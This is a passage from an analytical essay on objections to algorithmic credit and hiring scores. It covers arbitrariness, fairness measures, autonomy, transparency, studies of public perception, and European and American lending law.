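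Creel and Hellman accept that a lender that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong people who relied on the announcement, and that one that refuses people because of their race wrongs them. But these acts are wrong for reasons other than arbitrariness. By their reasoning, the neighbour who scored 619 has no complaint, because the cutoff serves the bank's aims well across all its applicants.

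They think the situation changes when many institutions make the same mistake about the same person. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one good applicant in 8,000. If they use the same score, all three will refuse the same one in 20.

Breaking up a monopoly may not solve this, because rival firms often train their models on the same data. Creel and Hellman's evidence comes mainly from image recognition, where different teams' models, trained on the same large collection of photographs, made similar mistakes. For instance, the models relied on background textures and confidently labelled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Creel and Hellman suspect that the same happens in hiring and lending, where usable data are scarcer, but they don't measure it.

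This weakens Zarsky's argument that people who lose once will gain on other occasions. The argument works if the losses fall on different people at different times. But if every lender consults the same file, a person who loses once will probably lose again, and the gains will go to others.

Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of most jobs or loans requires a justification even when the score is accurate. An arbitrary score is worse only because it provides no justification. They therefore propose breaking up the pattern of refusals. Several models are often equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, so one may wrongly reject Alice while another wrongly rejects Juan. An employer or lender could keep a set of good models and pick one at random for each decision. Alice and Juan would then each have a chance somewhere, with little or no loss to the institution.

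Citron and Pasquale object to differences between credit bureaus' scores, but an applicant whom one bureau underrates may still get a loan because another bureau rates them higher. If regulators made the bureaus agree without making them more accurate, a few people would lose that chance. Creel and Hellman seem right that being shut out everywhere is much worse than one arbitrary refusal. They are less convincing about single decisions with high stakes, and they accept that criminal justice, where people have other rights to an accurate decision, is different.

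### Deciding about people without them

The last objection concerns how a system treats people, whatever it decides about them. Danaher describes two ways scoring might fail to respect a person's dignity and autonomy. The system might use data collected without her informed consent, or it might be so complex that she cannot scrutinise it or take any meaningful part in the decision.

Danaher reports that Zarsky finds this objection the hardest to resolve. Transparency and procedural rights would reduce the harm, but Zarsky writes that such concerns are "inescapable when opting for an (often automated) algorithmic analysis with inherent complexities". This seems to be because better results don't answer the objection. Cleaner data can make a score more accurate, and an audit can make it less biased, but the borrower still has no part in the judgement. And the more a system's advantage comes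 from combining information beyond what a person could follow, the less its subjects can understand what they are consenting to or disputing.

Citron and Pasquale's proposals for individuals address part of the problem. They want each scoring system to keep an audit trail, a permanent record of the inferences behind each score, so that people can learn the basis of a decision and contest it. If a firm insists on secrecy, a court could order everyone involved to keep the details confidential, or neutral experts could examine the trail for the borrower. When Citron and Pasquale wrote, American law required credit bureaus to disclose four key factors behind a score, but not how much each one mattered. A factor such as "too many revolving accounts" told people little, since it was common even among those with high scores.

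These measures would let a borrower correct mistakes and plan ahead, but they would not give her a say in what the score measures. Review by a neutral expert might protect her interests very well, yet she would know no more than before. How much that matters depends on why people are owed explanations. Creel and Hellman list some practical reasons, which are that an explanation can expose the use of race or sex, show applicants what to improve, and let them correct false data. If explanations have no other value, a trustworthy auditor who did the same jobs would fully answer the autonomy objection.

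Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) disagree in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*. They observe that much of the writing on algorithms focuses on bias and harm, and use cases from criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation to argue that a system can also fail to respect people as agents. A teacher who loses her job because of a score she can't examine has a complaint even if the score is unbiased, because she can't tell whether she taught badly, what she should have done differently, or how to answer the people who dismissed her.

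Their argument supports Zarsky's view that the objection still holds when accuracy and fairness between groups improve. But it also suggests that the harm is easier to avoid than he says. Much of the teacher's complaint would disappear if the school used a simple, published measure and let her contest the result. A lender can use a short weighted sum instead of a model that nobody understands. If the simpler score is almost as accurate, a lender that uses the complex model is choosing the harm that comes with it.

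A loan applicant whom a bank correctly refuses after showing her the whole formula has a weaker complaint than the teacher, because she knows why she failed and what would change the answer. She may still want to tell someone about a new job that her file doesn't show, and an appeal would let her do so. Rubel, Castro and Pham also warn of "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a questionable decision by attributing it to an algorithm. A bank manager who says the computer refused the loan is doing this, because the bank chose the score and the cutoff. Publishing the formula does not stop him, but requiring a named employee to answer for each refusal might.

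## Reception in research and developments in law

### How researchers have used the article

In 2019, Lee and Björklund Larsen's *How should we theorize algorithms?* listed Zarsky among researchers who had begun asking questions about algorithmic decision-making. It did not discuss his categories, but its argument bears on his framework. One of its suggestions is that scholars, besides opening up opaque algorithms, could study how people interpret the results. For instance, Malte Ziewitz, who wrote the editorial essay for Zarsky's special issue, once walked around Oxford with a friend, following strict rules about where to turn, and the two were soon debating what the rules meant. If following rules on a walk takes this much interpretation, a decision that looks automated on paper may also involve a good deal of human judgement.

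The bibliography of *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) gives even less information about how the article was received. It lists the article beside a 2017 paper by Zarsky on discrimination theory. The text went online in October 2025 but draws on sources consulted in 2018, so it is poor evidence of recent interest.

Danaher borrowed Zarsky's classification. In his IEET summary, he presents the article as a diagram for people new to the debate, with efficiency and fairness as the two main branches. The diagram makes the objections easy to follow, but it has no branches for opacity and automation, which he discusses under each objection instead. Someone who remembers only the diagram will miss these two factors, which make up half of the framework.

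Other researchers have studied the tension between efficiency and fairness without citing Zarsky. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, examine how the efficient use of scarce public resources can widen gaps between groups, and their 60 references do not include Zarsky's article. Similar categories in later work are therefore weak evidence of the article's influence.

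### An earlier article on transparency

The philosopher Paul de Laat argued with Zarsky at some length about an earlier article, "Transparent Predictions" (2013). That article divides a predictive system into three stages (collecting data, building a model and using the model) and distinguishes three audiences for disclosure: oversight bodies, the people affected and the general public. De Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) adopts both distinctions, because a call for transparency has to specify what an organisation should disclose and to whom.

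Zarsky gave several reasons for transparency, such as keeping officials accountable and respecting people's right to know why a decision went against them, and tried to match each to particular stages. De Laat calls this "a futile exercise" in machine learning because the stages depend on each other. For example, a bank can't properly explain why its model penalises a certain kind of borrower without explaining the data from which the model learned.

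This is true of a full investigation of a model, but some complaints are narrower. A borrower who wants to correct a wrongly recorded late payment needs to see her own data, but she doesn't need to know how the bank trained its model.

De Laat starts from the position that organisations should disclose everything to everyone, then tests it against four objections: disclosure could leak private data, enable gaming, and reveal trade secrets, and it is pointless if nobody can understand the models. He finds that none applies to a hotel ranking based on guests' reviews. A hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, which is what guests want. A credit score is different because a record of card payments is only a sign of what the lender cares about. De Laat concludes that, for predictive systems, only oversight bodies should normally see everything. He would also prefer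 models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

According to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, Wieringa synthesised more than 200 articles and defined algorithmic accountability as an account that follows the stages of a system's life. Zarsky's 2013 scheme similarly follows a system through its stages, but this is an obvious way to divide up any software.

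### What counts as equal treatment

Zarsky's objection about protected groups seems to call for measuring whether a group does worse. Computer scientists have proposed several such measures, and they conflict. *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes* (Lepri, Oliver and colleagues, 2018) describes a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, except in special cases, a score can't meet three plausible conditions at once. The first is that a given score means the same risk in every group. The second is that people who turn out to have the predicted trait get the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who turn out not to have it do too.

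Suppose a score labels applicants either "safe", with a 10% chance of default, or "risky", with a 50% chance. The labels are equally reliable for two groups of 100 people, but one group has more people labeled "risky" than the other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 80 | 40 |
| Labelled risky | 20 | 60 |
| Would repay | 82 | 66 |
| Would repay but labelled risky | 10 (12%) | 30 (45%) |

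A lender and a critic can both be right when the lender says that "risky" means the same thing in both groups and the critic replies that good borrowers in group B are almost four times as likely to get the bad label. More disclosure would not settle this dispute, because both sides already have all the numbers.

Lepri and colleagues describe one response that Hardt later worked on. He and his co-authors showed how to adjust a score to remove one kind of disparity in errors, and illustrated the method with FICO scores and race. Their approach shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, which gives the lender a reason to predict better, so in Zarsky's terms a fairness rule creates pressure for efficiency.

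Moon and Guha show that the size of a gap depends on how one measures it. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of another receive housing. If a slightly larger budget raises both figures by one percentage point, the gap stays at 39 points, but the first group's advantage falls from 40 times to about 20 times. They applied this comparison to shelter data from a large North American city, using a model that gives families priority over single adults. With enough housing for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get a place. An official might see a gap of about one point, while a person waiting for housing might see that refugees had a 26% better chance. Reserving shares of the housing for families and single adults, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, halved that relative advantage to 13%.

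### What people think is fair

Researchers have also asked whether people mind being judged by a machine, which bears on Zarsky's concern about automation and fairness. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Fourteen of the studies compared human and algorithmic decisions, with mixed results. In one survey, 54% of respondents thought a computer would decide more fairly and 33% thought a human would. In several studies of hiring and criminal justice, people thought human decisions were fairer, mainly because they believed that algorithms ignore context.

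The type of task explains some of the disagreement. In one study, people thought algorithms were fairer for simple decisions and humans were fairer for complex ones. In another, people rated algorithms as more consistent and humans as more personable. Credit decisions are hard to classify as simple or complex because they can involve both adding up late payments and judging whether a new job makes up for them.

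The evidence on remedies is mixed too. Explanations made a decision seem fairer when they showed that the benefits were equal, and less fair when they showed that the benefits were uneven. Arguably, an explanation should lower people's opinion of an unfair decision. Letting people adjust the result made the process seem fairer. In a study of decisions at work, human oversight of an algorithm helped, but people still preferred a purely human decision.

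Two of the studies asked about loans directly. Participants could divide money equally among the candidates, give it all to the candidate most likely to repay, or divide it in proportion to the candidates' repayment rates. They thought the proportional division was fairest. Unlike the bank's cutoff, it would have given almost equal amounts to the neighbours who scored 619 and 621.

These findings concern people's opinions, which partly follow their interests. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them. In a later police experiment, *Artificial fairness?*, participants were about as likely to consider an officer's decision unbiased whether or not it involved an algorithm. They considered it less biased if it turned out well, although a biased decision can also turn out well. Most of the evidence comes from Western democracies,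 with 23 of the 39 reviewed studies from the United States.

Some studies also measure only part of what Zarsky means by fairness. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* asks people to weigh fairness against efficiency in decisions about loans and crime. It defines unfairness as a gap between two groups' false positive rates, partly because this is easy to explain. That definition covers one form of group disparity, but it doesn't cover a borrower's complaint that she had no chance to argue her case.

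### Has the work on fairness helped?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the fairness textbook with Barocas and Hardt, now thinks the field has focused on the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that a decade of work on algorithmic fairness has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He acknowledges that public pressure fixed some discriminatory systems, citing Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener, but he finds few such cases.

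Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors routinely audit their products for bias and advertise the results, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested a video interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video produced a much higher score. A tool like this could treat every group equally and still be useless. He thinks it would also demean applicants, who have to work out what a machine will score highly. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs such as retail and call centre work, so poorer people bear most of the harm, which an audit of a single tool would not detect.

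This criticism partly supports Zarsky. His framework has a separate heading for efficiency, so a bias audit can't replace evidence that a score works. It also covers the lack of explanations and appeals, a second problem that Narayanan emphasises. Narayanan observes that organisations have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide these protections, which need human staff and so reduce the savings from automation. In the Netherlands, an automated system for accusing people of welfare fraud led to a scandal, and the government resigned.

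But Narayanan's larger point is an objection to the way Zarsky divides the subject. Narayanan holds that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making process, including the institution and its staff, so it is a mistake to look for it in the algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for deciding bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Researchers attributed this to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. The cause was neither secrecy nor the absence of a human judge, so an analysis organised around opacity and automation could easily miss it.

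Zarsky's efficiency heading has a similar limit, because a system can be efficient only at a particular task. Narayanan points out that officials usually work out their priorities while choosing between specific policies, whereas a predictive model needs a stated goal from the start. If nobody in charge has settled that goal, programmers may choose whichever is easiest to compute. Zarsky's questions are still useful, but someone first has to ask what the score is for and who decided that.

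### Credit scores in European law

European law directly addresses Zarsky's own example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still request human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. These rights address the autonomy objection, and an appeal may also correct some errors. An EU directive had contained a similar rule since 1995, so the GDPR's restriction did not originate with Zarsky's article.

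In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" (C-634/21). After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court rejected the argument that a bureau only calculates a number and the bank makes the decision, which would have let bureaus avoid the restriction. Under that argument, borrowers might get no explanation, because the bureau would have no duty to give one and the bank might not know how the score worked.

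The ruling makes it harder for a bureau and a bank to each blame the other for a decision. Its reach depends on what "draws strongly" means. A bank could have an employee look at each file and argue that she makes the decision, even if she almost always follows the score.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned opacity. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the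 customer's.

This fits the distinction between secrecy and complexity quite well and answers part of the complaint about arbitrariness. A borrower refused at 619 could learn that a slightly older credit card would have got her the loan, though she might still think that a silly reason. Neither ruling sets a standard for how well a score must predict, and an explanation of one person's result can't reveal a pattern like the one Blattner and Nelson found across millions of files. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing those problems, since it classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality and accuracy. Narayanan thinks it remains to be seen whether the Act will work or lead to "compliance theater".

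In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions as a list of conditions under which they are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help lenders, since a human could make almost any credit decision. The proposal kept the right to human intervention, so it would shift the law towards allowing automated decisions that people can appeal afterwards. At the end of 2025 it still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

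### Disparate impact in American lending

American rules on disparate impact address a different objection, that scoring takes money and opportunities away from protected groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation has long also covered disparate impact. A lender could defend a neutral rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful rule could reasonably do so.

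The federal government began to retreat from this approach in 2025. An executive order in April directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing its regulation to say that the Act does not cover disparate impact. This change was also still a proposal at the end of the year. Deliberate discrimination, including the use of a neutral factor as a cover for race, would remain illegal under the proposed text.

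Housing is protected separately, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and an agency can't reverse that by amending its own regulation. Under the Bureau's proposal, a mortgage applicant could still challenge a neutral score under federal law for its effects. Someone refused a car loan on the same score would have to show that the lender meant to discriminate, which would be very hard in a case about thin credit files.
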